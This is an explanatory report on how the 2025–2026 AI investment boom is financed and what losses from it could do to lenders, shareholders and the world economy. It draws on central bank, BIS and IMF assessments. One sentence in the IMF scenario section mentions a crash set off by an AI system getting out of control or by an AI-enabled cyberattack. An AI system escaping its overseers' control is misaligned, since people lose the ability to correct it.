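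Its claim about economic benefits is less convincing. If AI let every accounting firm do its work in half the time, competition would force the firms to lower their fees, and cheap rival models would force AI developers to lower their prices. Businesses that need accountants would be better off, and the economy would be more productive, even if the owners of the data centers lost money. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, without enough revenue, companies would build fewer data centers and improve their models more slowly, so some of the benefits would come late or not at all.

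The bank's advice that Taiwanese companies adopt AI faster fits both versions, since every paying user adds revenue and may also become more productive. But Taiwan is a small part of world demand for AI services, so faster adoption there would probably raise Taiwanese productivity much more than the returns of American cloud companies.

Forecasts of a large AI market don't show that AI investment will pay back, because the market they measure includes some of that investment. In December the bank cited a forecast from Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, which expected the market to grow from $430 billion in 2025 to $1.26 trillion in 2029, or 32% a year from 2024. That market includes hardware as well as software and services. When Microsoft buys a server, the purchase adds to the market, but for Microsoft it is a cost that later revenue has to cover. The institute's figure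 for 2026 was $571 billion, less than the capital spending brokers expected from five companies that year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because capital spending also covers things outside the AI market, such as land.

### How well the dot-com comparison has held up

In the late 1990s investors put huge sums into American technology, media and telecommunications companies. Many of these companies had no profits when they went public, and investors valued them on hopes of growth. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 221.5% between the end of 1997 and 10 March 2000. Then revenue and profits disappointed, accounting scandals damaged confidence, and by October 2002 the index had fallen 77.9%, to below its level at the end of 1997.

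In its December 2025 comparison, the central bank found that both booms grew out of high expectations for a new technology, which pushed up technology shares and concentrated money in them. It nevertheless judged the market less feverish than in 2000, for the following reasons:

| | Dot-com bubble | AI boom, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How companies paid for investment | Mostly venture capital and debt, with uncertain revenue | Mostly steady, predictable revenue |
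| Rise in the Nasdaq | 221.5% (end of 1997 to March 2000) | 125.8% (2022 low to 15 December 2025) |
| Nasdaq price-to-earnings ratio | 64.9 (March 2000) | 30.5 (November 2025) |
| New share listings in the United States | 388 (1999) | 51 (first three quarters of 2025) |

The claim that companies pay for AI mostly out of steady revenue has weakened the most since then. By December 2026 the IMF put circular financing among AI companies at slightly more than $1 trillion, with debt supporting about two-thirds of it, as 杜 reports. At the same conference Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, said that some large AI companies were borrowing heavily and financing smaller ones, which made them resemble financial firms. (Pan was contrasting other countries with China, where he said developers relied more on selling shares, so he had a reason to stress the difference.)

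The IMF's figure covers only part of AI investment, and it does not mean that the cloud companies pay for two-thirds of their data centers with loans. Those companies still have large profits from other businesses, which most dot-com companies never had. In May 2026 the central bank still considered the big technology companies financially sound. In December the bank had quoted Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, who said that the AI boom relied less on debt than the dot-com bubble, but that heavy borrowing, if it came, could magnify losses. His warning now looks more relevant because much of that borrowing has since taken place.

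The share-price comparison supports the bank's view even more strongly than its own figures show. The dot-com rise averaged roughly 70% a year over a little more than two years, while the AI rise averaged roughly 32% a year over almost three. The bank also measured the AI rise from the bottom of a slump, which makes it look bigger. But the bank measured the dot-com bubble to its peak, and nobody knew whether the AI boom had peaked. A smaller rise also does not rule out a sharp fall. In late July 2026, South Korean shares, which also depend heavily on technology companies, fell so steeply that circuit breakers stopped trading twice.

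The Nasdaq's price-to-earnings ratio, which divides share prices by yearly profits, was 30.5, less than half its level in March 2000. This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence that investors were not repeating the dot-com bubble, but it is reassuring only if the profits last, and a building boom makes profits look better than they are. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of equipment, the sellers record $10 billion of revenue at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over the equipment's expected life, at $2 billion a year for five years. In the first year, the companies' combined profits rise even if no final customer has paid for any AI. If the equipment lasts only three years, the buyer should have recorded about $3.3 billion a year, so it will have overstated its profits by about $1.3 billion in each of those years. The lower ratio evidently did not reassure Governor Yang,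 whose worry about AI valuations SETN reported in July 2026.

The count of new listings was always a weak indicator. The bank compared nine months of 2025 with a full year of 1999, though the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. More importantly, AI developers have raised very large sums from private investors before listing, whereas many dot-com companies went public early. A single listing can now raise more money than hundreds of small ones. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale showed that public investors were willing to put enormous sums into AI, but the bank would count it as one company. It was not the kind of speculation that brought down many internet start-ups, because Anthropic already had a large and growing business.

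The BIS was more pessimistic than Taiwan's central bank. In its annual economic report of June 2026, it described investors as exuberant and judged that AI had attracted capital far beyond its commercial returns, much as the internet did in the 1990s, according to SETN's *「央行中的央行」示警2變數戳破AI泡沫 恐毀滅性反噬大量家庭* (2026). It accepted that AI might well raise productivity, but thought that money was circulating within a more closed group of companies than in the dot-com years. Capital normally runs ahead of returns early in any large investment, so the comparison is worrying only if the returns don't arrive in time.

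Finally, the bank argued that physical investment can be useful even when investors lose money. After the dot-com crash, companies continued to build digital infrastructure, which became the basis of the modern internet. The bank expected AI to go through a similar period of adjustment before it raised productivity. This is a good reason to expect lasting benefits from AI, but not to expect that the people paying for the data centers will recover their money. The argument also applies less well to chips than to the fiber-optic cables of the 1990s, which could sit unused for years and still carry traffic. The buildings and power connections of 2026 could also sit unused for years, but the chips would lose most of their value if demand arrived five years late.

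## How is AI investment financed, and what could go wrong?

The large cloud companies still pay for roughly half of their AI investment with their own cash, but in 2026 they and their suppliers borrowed far more than in any earlier year of the boom. Some of this borrowing is done through separate companies or long contracts, so it does not count as the cloud companies' debt. Financing risk is the danger that borrowers cannot repay or renew such funding and lenders and investors lose money.

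Taiwan's Academia Sinica shared the central bank's concern. In July 2026 it named high leverage in the AI sector as a key risk, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues in *Academia Sinica Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Growth Forecast to 10.16%*. Leverage is the use of borrowed money to hold assets, which magnifies gains and losses.

### Cash and share sales

The boom began with cloud companies spending their own profits, so only their shareholders stood to lose. In its half-yearly stability report in November 2026, the US Federal Reserve found that strong cash flows had limited their need to borrow, at least until this year, according to a summary by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*美联储重磅报告*, 2026).

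Cash no longer covers the whole bill, which brokers put at $786.4 billion for the five largest cloud companies in 2026. The Bank of England expects such companies to sell more than $305 billion of bonds this year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has raised almost $85 billion by selling shares. That leaves roughly $400 billion, or half, to come mostly from cash. (The estimate is rough, because companies also use bonds to repay old debts, and they have other loans.)

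The share of AI investment that companies can cover with cash is probably shrinking. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) shows free cash flow falling at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and analysts expected it to fall further. Analysts' forecasts of the five companies' capital spending in 2028 rose from less than $600 billion in December 2025 to over $1 trillion in July 2026. Morgan Stanley estimated that debt could supply more than half of the outside money that data centers need between 2026 and 2028.

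Share sales are the safest kind of outside funding for the financial system, because the company never has to repay the money. The buyers of Alphabet's new shares got a claim on its future profits, and Alphabet got cash it can spend on construction, chips and servers. If the data centers earn little, new and old shareholders will both lose, but they cannot force Alphabet into default. Selling shares does not necessarily reduce borrowing, though. The Bank of England pointed out that new share capital preserves a company's capacity to take on debt, and it expected both share sales and borrowing to grow because the companies need so much money.

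### Bonds and bank loans

A bond is a loan that a company splits into pieces and sells to investors, who can trade them. Cloud companies have borrowed mainly through bonds, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The Bank of England expects them to issue $305 billion of bonds in 2026. That is more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade ratings, which rating agencies think are unlikely to default.

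The Federal Reserve used a wider definition that also includes other borrowers and private deals. Yicai reports that companies had issued over $680 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Their outstanding publicly traded AI-related debt came to more than $1.1 trillion.

Pension funds, insurers and bond funds buy many of these bonds, so ordinary savers bear much of the loss if a borrower defaults. Some of these savers are European, since by August Amazon and Alphabet had become the year's biggest corporate borrowers in the euro bond market, according to Arise TV's *AI spending by US tech giants could squeeze euro bond market*. Many others never chose to lend to AI companies, but their money is in funds that track the market for investment-grade dollar bonds, and these funds have to buy more technology bonds as the sector grows. JP Morgan expected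 technology to overtake banks as the largest sector in that market by the end of 2026.

Weaker companies are borrowing too. In the first half of 2026 AI companies sold 41% of new American high-yield bonds, not counting those that replaced older debt. High-yield bonds pay more interest because their issuers are more likely to default. At the end of 2025 AI companies made up only 1% of JP Morgan's index of such bonds, so investors have very little experience of how AI companies' high-yield bonds perform in a downturn.

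Banks are exposed to AI investment both directly and indirectly. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies involved in financing AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That figure includes large technology firms and utilities, which have plenty of other income, so the amount that depends on AI paying off must be much smaller. It also includes private credit vehicles. A bank that lends to one of these can lose money on a data center it never lent to directly, and the bank's shareholders absorb that loss first.

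### Private credit and loans secured on chips

Private credit funds lend money from insurers, pension funds and, increasingly, individuals. These investors bear the losses. The Bank of England's July report cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. A dollar figure for 2026 is harder to give because, according to the Federal Reserve, sizeable private deals made it difficult to measure how much AI debt was outstanding.

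Some of these funds are already under strain for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Bank of England reported in July that investors were asking for their money back from several funds open to individuals, and that some funds were limiting withdrawals. According to Yicai, American funds of this type were still limiting withdrawals in November, and investors were still taking money out. A fund that has to repay investors has less to lend to new data centers, even if all its existing AI loans are good.

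If a borrower defaults on a loan secured on chips, the lender may seize and sell the chips, but it loses whatever the sale does not cover. Up to mid-2026, most AI debt paid for buildings and facilities, not the chips inside them, but this is likely to change. JP Morgan estimated that AI chips may need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years, or about $400 billion a year.

Chipmakers support such loans by guaranteeing the resale value of the chips. If the chips sell for less than the guaranteed amount, the chipmaker pays the difference, so it bears part of the lender's risk on hardware it sold.

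### Data centers that the user does not own

A cloud company can also rent a data center from a separate company, often one set up to own only that project. The separate company borrows to build the data center and repays the lenders out of the rent. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of the $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana. That deal dates from 2025, but many of the contracts behind the 2026 totals work the same way.

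Meta formed a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which took 80% of it. The venture sold bonds with a yield of 6.58% and a fairly high credit rating of A+ to help fund the construction of a data center. Meta pays rent to use the data center. The bondholders are paid first from that rent, and the owners keep what remains. Every $10 billion of bonds requires about $658 million a year in interest, however much AI work the data center does. If the rent stopped, Blue Owl and Meta would lose their stakes first and the bondholders would lose next, except where Meta had promised to make up the difference.

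The debt belongs to the venture, so Meta does not report it as its own. Meta owes the rent, but under American accounting rules a lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet (its statement of what it owns and owes) only when the building comes into use. A company can therefore commit to many years of payments well before its reported debt goes up.

Three central banks have tried to add up such promises:

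- The Federal Reserve counted over $3 trillion at seven technology companies, in leases that have not started, guarantees of resale value and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that these have grown faster than the companies' debt.
- The European Central Bank (ECB) counted more than $4 trillion at eight companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic, as of the second quarter of 2026. This was well above the liabilities on their balance sheets.
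- The Bank of England arrived at slightly more than $4 trillion for the cloud companies, but it included debt they had already issued, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

These totals overlap, so they should not be added together. They are also less alarming than they look, because the companies will pay over many years and get computing in return. But a take-or-pay contract commits a company to pay even if demand for AI falls, whereas it could cut its own building plans.

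### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Circular financing, which Taiwan's central bank described in May, exposes a supplier to the same customer as both an investor and a seller. Suppose a chipmaker invests $2 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on that chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $2 billion of sales, but in effect it has swapped chips for shares. If the developer fails, the chipmaker's shares in it become worthless and the chipmaker loses any repeat orders. The best available figure for such arrangements in 2026 is the IMF's estimate of slightly more than $1 trillion.

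Anthropic's $81 billion share listing in November shows how outside money enters one of these loops. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, which buy chips from Nvidia. All three own stakes in Anthropic, so much of the investors' money is likely to end up as revenue at companies that already owned its shares. Changes in the value of those stakes also count towards the owners' profits. Lichtenberg notes that "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon comes from revaluing their holdings in Anthropic.

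The listing made Anthropic's financing less circular in one respect, because the new cash came from public investors rather than Anthropic's suppliers. If Anthropic disappoints, those investors would share the loss. But Amazon and Alphabet would still lose some reported profit, and they would also lose some cloud revenue if Anthropic cut its spending.

### What borrowing does to the $10 billion cluster

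The $10 billion cluster from the payback calculation had to earn about $2.5 billion a year after running costs. Suppose its owner puts in $2 billion and borrows $8 billion at 8%, to repay in equal instalments over five years. The yearly payment, which lenders call debt service, is:

debt service = $8 billion × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08^−5) ≈ $2.0 billion

If all goes to plan, the owner keeps about $0.5 billion a year. The next table shows the results if the cluster generates more or less cash than planned every year. The last two columns show annual rates of return over the five years, assuming the equipment is worth nothing at the end.

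| Cash compared with plan | Cash per year | Left after debt service | Owner's return without debt | Owner's return with debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% more | $3.26 billion | $1.25 billion | 19% | 56% |
| As planned | $2.50 billion | $0.50 billion | 8% | 8% |
| 20% less | $2.00 billion | $0 | about 0% | loses all $2 billion |
| 30% less | $1.75 billion | −$0.25 billion | −4% | loses all $2 billion |

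The first row shows why owners like to borrow. With a 20% shortfall, though, an owner without debt still gets the $10 billion back, while an owner who borrowed loses everything. With a 30% shortfall, if the cluster has no other source of money, the lenders take all the cash and still receive an eighth less than they are due.

A steady shortfall is also a fairly optimistic assumption. If the cluster earned $2.5 billion in its first year and 30% less each year after that, as newer chips brought rents down, it would already miss part of its second payment.

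### How a loan can go bad

Spreading the same $8 billion loan over ten years would cut debt service to about $1.2 billion a year, which the planned cash would cover twice over. But after five years the owner would still owe about $4.8 billion, and the chips might be nearly worthless. Even if the land, buildings and power connections kept their full value of $3 billion, the lender would be about $1.8 billion short. The owner could buy new chips and carry on, but would need another large loan.

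This mismatch exists in the real market. The Bank of England found that AI debt has mostly had terms of more than ten years, because large bond investors prefer to lend for that long. Most of the debt paid for buildings, which can last that long but lose value if they cannot supply the power and cooling that the latest chips need.

Short loans have the opposite problem, because they can come due before the owner has earned enough to repay them. Suppose the cluster's loan follows the five-year schedule but the balance is due after two years, when the owner still owes about $5.2 billion. Renewing it at 12% raises debt service to $2.15 billion a year. The planned cash still covers that, but the owner can survive a shortfall of only 14%, down from 20%. If nobody will renew the loan, the owner has to find two years' worth of cash at once. A refusal does far more damage than a higher rate, and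 lenders tend to refuse when many borrowers need money at the same time.

The cloud companies face a milder version of this. They seldom need to renew loans to keep existing data centers running, but they need new loans to keep building at the current pace. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament, ECB president Lagarde (2026) wrote that the companies' heavy borrowing has already made their debt more expensive in both dollars and euros.

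If the cluster's owner defaults after two years, the lender can sell the collateral, but a sale at $4 billion would leave the lender $1.2 billion short. Borrowers are most likely to default when AI demand is weak and used chips sell for the least, and several lenders may be trying to sell similar chips in the same month.

If the chipmaker had guaranteed the full $5.2 billion, it would have to cover the lender's $1.2 billion loss, probably in a year when it was also selling fewer new chips. A chipmaker that had guaranteed fifty such clusters would owe $60 billion. That liability might hardly show on its balance sheet beforehand, which is why the Federal Reserve thinks these companies could be much more exposed to a downturn than their reported liabilities suggest.

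Citigroup is a well-known precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, it had put assets into investment vehicles that it did not count on its own balance sheet. In December 2007, it said it would take back $49 billion of these assets to prevent forced sales and downgrades of the vehicles' credit ratings. If AI earnings disappoint, the ECB expects a slower process, in which the debt gradually moves onto the cloud companies' balance sheets and their credit ratings suffer.

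Finally, several lenders can depend on one customer without knowing it. Suppose an AI developer rents four clusters like this one, and a bank, a bond fund, a private credit fund and an insurer have each lent $8 billion against a different one. Each lender sees a single loan with its own collateral. If the developer stops paying, all $32 billion is at risk at once, and the clusters' owners compete for new tenants by cutting rents. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that complex financing could make it harder for investors to identify who bears the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). If lenders cannot tell which of their competitors have lost money, they may stop lending to all of them.

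### What the Bank of England and the ECB found

In July the Bank of England judged that AI companies' fairly low debt at the start of the year had limited the risk so far, but it warned that their debt was rising quickly. Investors had easily absorbed the new bonds, and the Bank found little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers.

The July report also tests the effects of a large fall in AI valuations. In that scenario, American shares lose 45% over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points, and British output falls by 2.2%. Although the crisis starts in the stock market, more expensive corporate borrowing accounts for about half of the fall in output, and lower share prices for about 36%. British banks had already withstood harsher stress tests.

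The tone was more worried by November, when the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judged that stress in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread to others. The bank also thought that the demand for capital might be helping to raise interest rates around the world. In one week of November, shortly before the report, the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value. They regained part of it, and Morningstar reports that the effects on other markets were limited. That is mildly reassuring, but prices moved because expectations had changed, and no large borrower had stopped paying.

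The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* of May 2026 has a special feature on stress in private credit. A simulated severe shock caused only "limited" direct losses at euro-area financial firms, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*, but the ECB warned that this could change if those firms lent much more to AI companies. The ECB also compared private credit with the American subprime mortgages behind the 2008 crisis. Ara's *The ECB warns of the AI bubble* explains that the two markets are similar in dollar terms, but private credit is only about half as large as subprime was relative to the American economy, and most of its funding is long-term.

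In her letter of 6 November, Lagarde said European holdings of AI debt were still low and that she expected any trouble to come mainly through falling share prices. She saw no significant effect on European governments' borrowing costs, and only small, temporary effects on similar companies. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly reports that banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but warns that they could suffer through their strong links with other financial firms.

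The sharpest warning is in a box in the same review, *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, by six of the bank's staff (Puga, 2026). It likens the rapid shift towards debt to both the dot-com and the subprime bubbles. The comparison is sound in that companies keep obligations off their balance sheets and outsiders find them hard to trace. It is weaker for the borrowers, because subprime mortgages went to households that often could not afford them, whereas the biggest AI borrowers are among the most profitable companies in the world.

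### Does the borrowers' profitability make the debt safe?

The cloud companies' own bonds seem fairly safe, because most of the five companies have low debt ratios and credit ratings of AA− or above. In the cluster example, a 30% shortfall leaves a gap of $250 million a year, which a company like Microsoft could cover without much trouble. Even if many data centers failed, such a company's shareholders would probably lose a great deal before its bondholders lost anything. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees still judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate in their paper *Financing the AI boom*.

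Slok (2026), in a paper for an ECB forum, points out that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds provide much of the money, and that they can wait out a bad year without selling because they have no depositors who can withdraw everything overnight. But his example is a data center with a useful life of twenty years, which fits the building much better than the chips. Private credit funds that let individuals withdraw money are less able to wait, as their troubles in 2026 have shown.

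Cloud companies' profits are least reassuring when someone else has done the borrowing. A profitable cloud company can pay the rent on a data center, but it owes only what its lease requires. When the lease ends, it can move to a newer data center and leave the owner with an old building and an unpaid loan. It can also stop ordering from a supplier that has borrowed to expand. In a downturn, a cloud company would cut such costs to protect its profits, which would help its own lenders but shift the loss to smaller companies and their lenders.

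The terms of the leases and guarantees therefore matter more to these lenders than the tenant's credit rating. A cloud company's profits protect the lender if the company has committed to pay for as long as the debt lasts. If it can leave after a few years, the lender is relying on demand for AI computing at that time. The $4 trillion estimates do not separate the two cases, and outsiders cannot easily do so because many of the contracts are private.

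## How could AI losses slow the world economy?

If AI investment disappointed, companies would buy less equipment, shareholders would spend less, and lenders would charge more for credit, even to borrowers with no connection to AI. Two published accounts of an October 2026 IMF scenario differ, but in the more plausible one, a retreat from AI investment lowers world output by up to 0.4% by 2028. That would slow the world economy without causing a global recession, but a crash in share prices that also froze lending could do several times as much damage.

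### Less investment and trade

A cloud company that cancels a data center stops paying builders, electricians and equipment makers. These suppliers then cut staff and their own orders, and the workers who lose pay spend less. Some of these firms could fail. The contractors that design and build data centers have comparatively weak balance sheets, according to the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its June annual report.

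Growth can slow even if AI spending doesn't fall, because GDP growth depends on how much investment changes from one year to the next. The four large American cloud companies planned to spend up to $312 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase of roughly 1% of American GDP. Some of that increase goes to imports, so it adds less than a percentage point to American growth. If the companies spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, their direct contribution to growth would be zero.

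An actual cut would subtract from growth. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend over $10 trillion on data centers and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, according to Phoenix, a Chinese news outlet that retold a Wall Street Journal report. That averages about $1.4 trillion a year, or 3.6% of GDP. If companies cut this spending by a quarter:

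fall in demand = 3.6% of GDP × 25% = 0.9% of GDP, or about $360 billion a year

If half of the canceled spending would have gone on imports, American output would fall by about 0.45% and other countries would lose about $180 billion of exports. The IMF expects the American economy to grow 2.3% in 2027, so this would reduce growth to a little under 1.9%, before any effect on shareholders or lenders. If the import share were higher, the United States would lose less and its foreign suppliers would lose more.

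Those suppliers would struggle to find other customers. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were over 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were a fifth higher. Phoenix notes that this export boom has masked weak consumption in Asia, so there may be little else to support growth there if orders stop.

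### Lower share prices

People who own shares tend to spend more when prices rise and less when they fall, which economists call the wealth effect:

fall in yearly spending = lasting loss of wealth × spending response

If American households lost $10 trillion on their shares and cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar lost, they would spend $300 billion less a year, or about 1.4% of the roughly $22 trillion that American consumers spend. Economists commonly use estimates of 2 to 5 cents, which would put the fall between $200 billion and $500 billion. The effect on spending therefore depends about as much on how households respond as on the size of the crash.

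The loss also has to last. The Nasdaq companies lost $4 trillion in one week of November. If that loss had been permanent and American households had owned all the shares, a response of 3 cents per dollar lost would have reduced spending by about $120 billion a year. But foreigners own some of the shares and prices partly recovered, so the effect was probably much smaller.

A given percentage fall in share prices would probably hurt more than it used to. The BIS found that American households' holdings of shares and mutual funds have more than doubled relative to their disposable income since 2010. Richer households own most of the shares, however, and can usually keep up their spending by saving less, which limits the damage.

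American losses would also spread abroad, because American companies make up about 64% of the MSCI Global share index, which the BIS uses to represent the world market. Foreign investors bought many more shares in the American AI giants between 2022 and 2026, according to Yicai. They could also lose on the exchange rate, since the dollar weakens in the IMF's scenario. A European investor whose American shares fell 30% while the dollar lost 10% against the euro would be down 37% in euros.

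### Dearer credit for everyone

Borrowing for AI has spread across bonds, bank loans and private credit, so losses on it would reach many kinds of lender. Even borrowers that kept paying would look riskier. For example, a company with assets worth $100 million and debts of $60 million has a $40 million buffer to protect its lenders. If investors decide that the assets are worth only $80 million, the buffer halves, and lenders will want more interest because default is more likely.

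Lenders that lost money on AI loans would have less to lend. Suppose a bank has made $100 billion of loans and keeps capital (its shareholders' money) equal to 10% of its loans. If it loses $2 billion on AI loans, it has $98 billion of loans left and $8 billion of capital, which is enough for only $80 billion of loans. The bank has to raise new capital, which is hard during a crash, or cut its lending by another $18 billion. Much of that cut could fall on shops, farms and factories that never borrowed for AI.

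Private credit funds could pass on losses in a similar way. The BIS found that funds specializing in direct loans to companies had quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. These loans were larger than the funds' other loans but had broadly similar interest rates and repayment periods, which made the BIS doubt that lenders were charging enough for the risk. The funds also lend to many small and medium-sized companies, which account for a large share of new jobs. If investors withdrew their money, those companies might be unable to renew their loans.

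Share prices and credit often worsen together, especially for weaker borrowers. But the BIS acknowledges that large crashes in both at once are rare. Its two examples are the 2008 financial crisis and March 2020, when investors rushed to turn assets into cash at the start of the pandemic.

### How the losses could feed on each other

Circular financing would help trouble at one company spread to the others. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), an IMF summary of its October stability report, describes a review of 14 such deals since 2023. In these deals, companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for commitments expected to bring $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If the companies that received the money ran into trouble, investors would expect less of that revenue, and the shares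 of the companies counting on it would fall. The debt from the deals would also lose value.

The damage could then come back to the cloud companies through their ordinary customers:

1. An AI developer earns less than expected and cuts its orders for computing.
2. Shares in its suppliers fall, and their lenders ask for higher interest.
3. Cloud companies cancel data centers that no longer look profitable at the higher rates.
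4. Construction workers and shareholders spend less, and other businesses find it harder to borrow.
5. Those businesses cut their advertising and software budgets, which reduces the profits that cloud companies use to pay for AI.

The total loss depends on how much further spending is lost at each step. If every dollar of lost spending led to another 30 cents of lost spending, those 30 cents to another 9, and so on, an initial loss of $1 would grow to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about $1.43. If frightened lenders cut credit and the 30 cents rose to 60, the total would be $2.50. A credit freeze can therefore make a moderate loss severe even if the original AI losses are no larger.

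The trouble could also start outside AI. The BIS warned that central banks might have to raise interest rates to control inflation from the war in Iran, and that higher rates could bring down share prices after a long period of risk-taking. AI companies would then find it harder to raise money even if their revenue grew as planned.

Governments and central banks normally soften a downturn by spending more and cutting interest rates. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, told Yicai that governments had little room to do so now, and that central banks would stay focused on inflation unless the shock pushed prices down. A collapse in AI spending might do that, because it would reduce demand for electricity, memory chips and construction. Central banks could probably cut rates if energy prices were also falling, but they would have a harder choice if an AI crash coincided with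 an oil shortage.

### What worried the Bank for International Settlements in June

The BIS based much of its case on comparisons between the AI boom and American canal building in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. In each case, a real technological breakthrough attracted more capital than the returns could justify, and the BIS found that the reversal in investment led to a recession. These examples show that a boom in a useful technology can still cause a recession, but not how often this happens, because the BIS picked four booms that ended badly. The crash after 1929 also had causes that had little to do with electrification, such as bank failures.

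The BIS took the thirty largest companies in each of the American, European and Japanese share indexes in March 2026 and calculated how fast their profits would have to grow to justify their share prices. For the largest companies, the required growth was well above what companies had recently achieved, and it often exceeded even the fast growth of some technology firms. The calculation assumes that dividends grow at the same rate as profits in the long run. It also depends on the return investors require, because slower growth could justify the same prices if investors accepted a lower return.

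The BIS also modeled the race for market dominance, which it saw as a driver of the investment boom. In adverse scenarios, the sector as a whole spends more than it gets back. In the most stressed cases, some partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers break up, and investors sell AI debt at fire-sale prices. The BIS based the model's values on actual AI deals and evidence from earlier booms. The results depend on the size of the prize the companies are competing for, which nobody knows.

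The BIS saw the main danger in existing financial weaknesses that could magnify an AI bust. Credit markets were beginning to price in some of this risk. The average cost of insuring the debt of fourteen fairly creditworthy AI companies, including Alphabet, Nvidia and TSMC, had risen somewhat, even though share prices still implied large gains. Aldasoro and colleagues had pointed to a similar tension in January, and thought the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations.

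### The IMF's forecasts and its AI crash scenario

The IMF's baseline forecast, published on 13 October 2026, is for world growth to slow from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026 and recover to 3.4% in 2027. It already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, as Kurtenbach notes. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also assumes an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027.

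The national forecasts in the next table come from *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%* (后, 2026). The last column combines the trade figures with the IMF's findings on how closely different share markets follow AI stocks.

| Economy | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Likely main exposure to an AI crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 2.3% | Less investment, and less spending by shareholders |
| South Korea | 3.3% | 2.8% | Fewer chip exports, and a share market closely tied to AI |
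| Japan | 0.7% | 0.7% | Fewer equipment exports, and a share market closely tied to AI |
| Euro area | 1.1% | 1.2% | Losses on American shares |
| United Kingdom | 1.3% | 1.2% | Losses on American shares |
| Emerging and developing economies | 3.7% | 4.4% | Mostly indirect, except for technology suppliers |

Phoenix describes three possible paths for AI set out by the IMF. In the best, wide use of AI raises productivity and brings strong growth with controlled inflation. In the second, AI works but chipmakers and other suppliers cannot keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise before the benefits arrive. In the worst, AI or its profits fall far short of expectations and investors lose confidence, perhaps after an AI system gets out of control or someone uses one in a devastating cyberattack. American investment and Asian exports fall, and share prices plunge. The IMF did not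 say which path was most likely.

Accounts differ on the size of the worst scenario. Yicai reports that it lowers world GDP by up to 0.4%, investment by up to 1.3% and consumption by up to 0.6% by 2028. Phoenix reports that it cuts world growth by up to 1.3 percentage points in 2028. If growth would otherwise have stayed at 3.4%, it would fall to about 2.1%, the weakest year since the pandemic.

Yicai's version is probably right. Phoenix's figure for GDP is the same as Yicai's for investment, which suggests a mix-up. Yicai's figures for consumption and investment also point to a smaller loss. Consumption is a little over half of world output and investment a little over a quarter, so even if both fell by the full amount in the same year, output would fall by about 0.7%.

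A 0.6% fall in world consumption is about $400 billion a year. If shareholders cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar they lose, they would have to lose about $13 trillion to cause a fall that large, roughly three times what the Nasdaq companies lost in their bad week in November. The IMF's scenario is therefore a serious crash, but not the worst imaginable.

In the Bank of England's July scenario, British output fell by 2.2%, more than five times the IMF's figure for the world, even though British shares follow AI stocks less closely than Asian ones do. Regulators design stress tests to be severe, so this is not a better estimate of what will happen. But more expensive corporate borrowing reduced output more than lower share prices did, so credit may be the more dangerous channel.

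The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report*, published the same day, lists an AI-driven market correction as one of three main risks, alongside rising government borrowing costs and cyberattacks. According to 耿 and 刘 (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, none of these risks necessarily threatens financial stability by itself. They become dangerous if existing weaknesses amplify them, such as borrowers having too much debt or many investors holding the same assets. The IMF therefore recommended limiting leverage in AI and private credit, which would reduce the damage from a crash without anyone having to predict its timing.

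### How the Taiwanese central bank's concern compares

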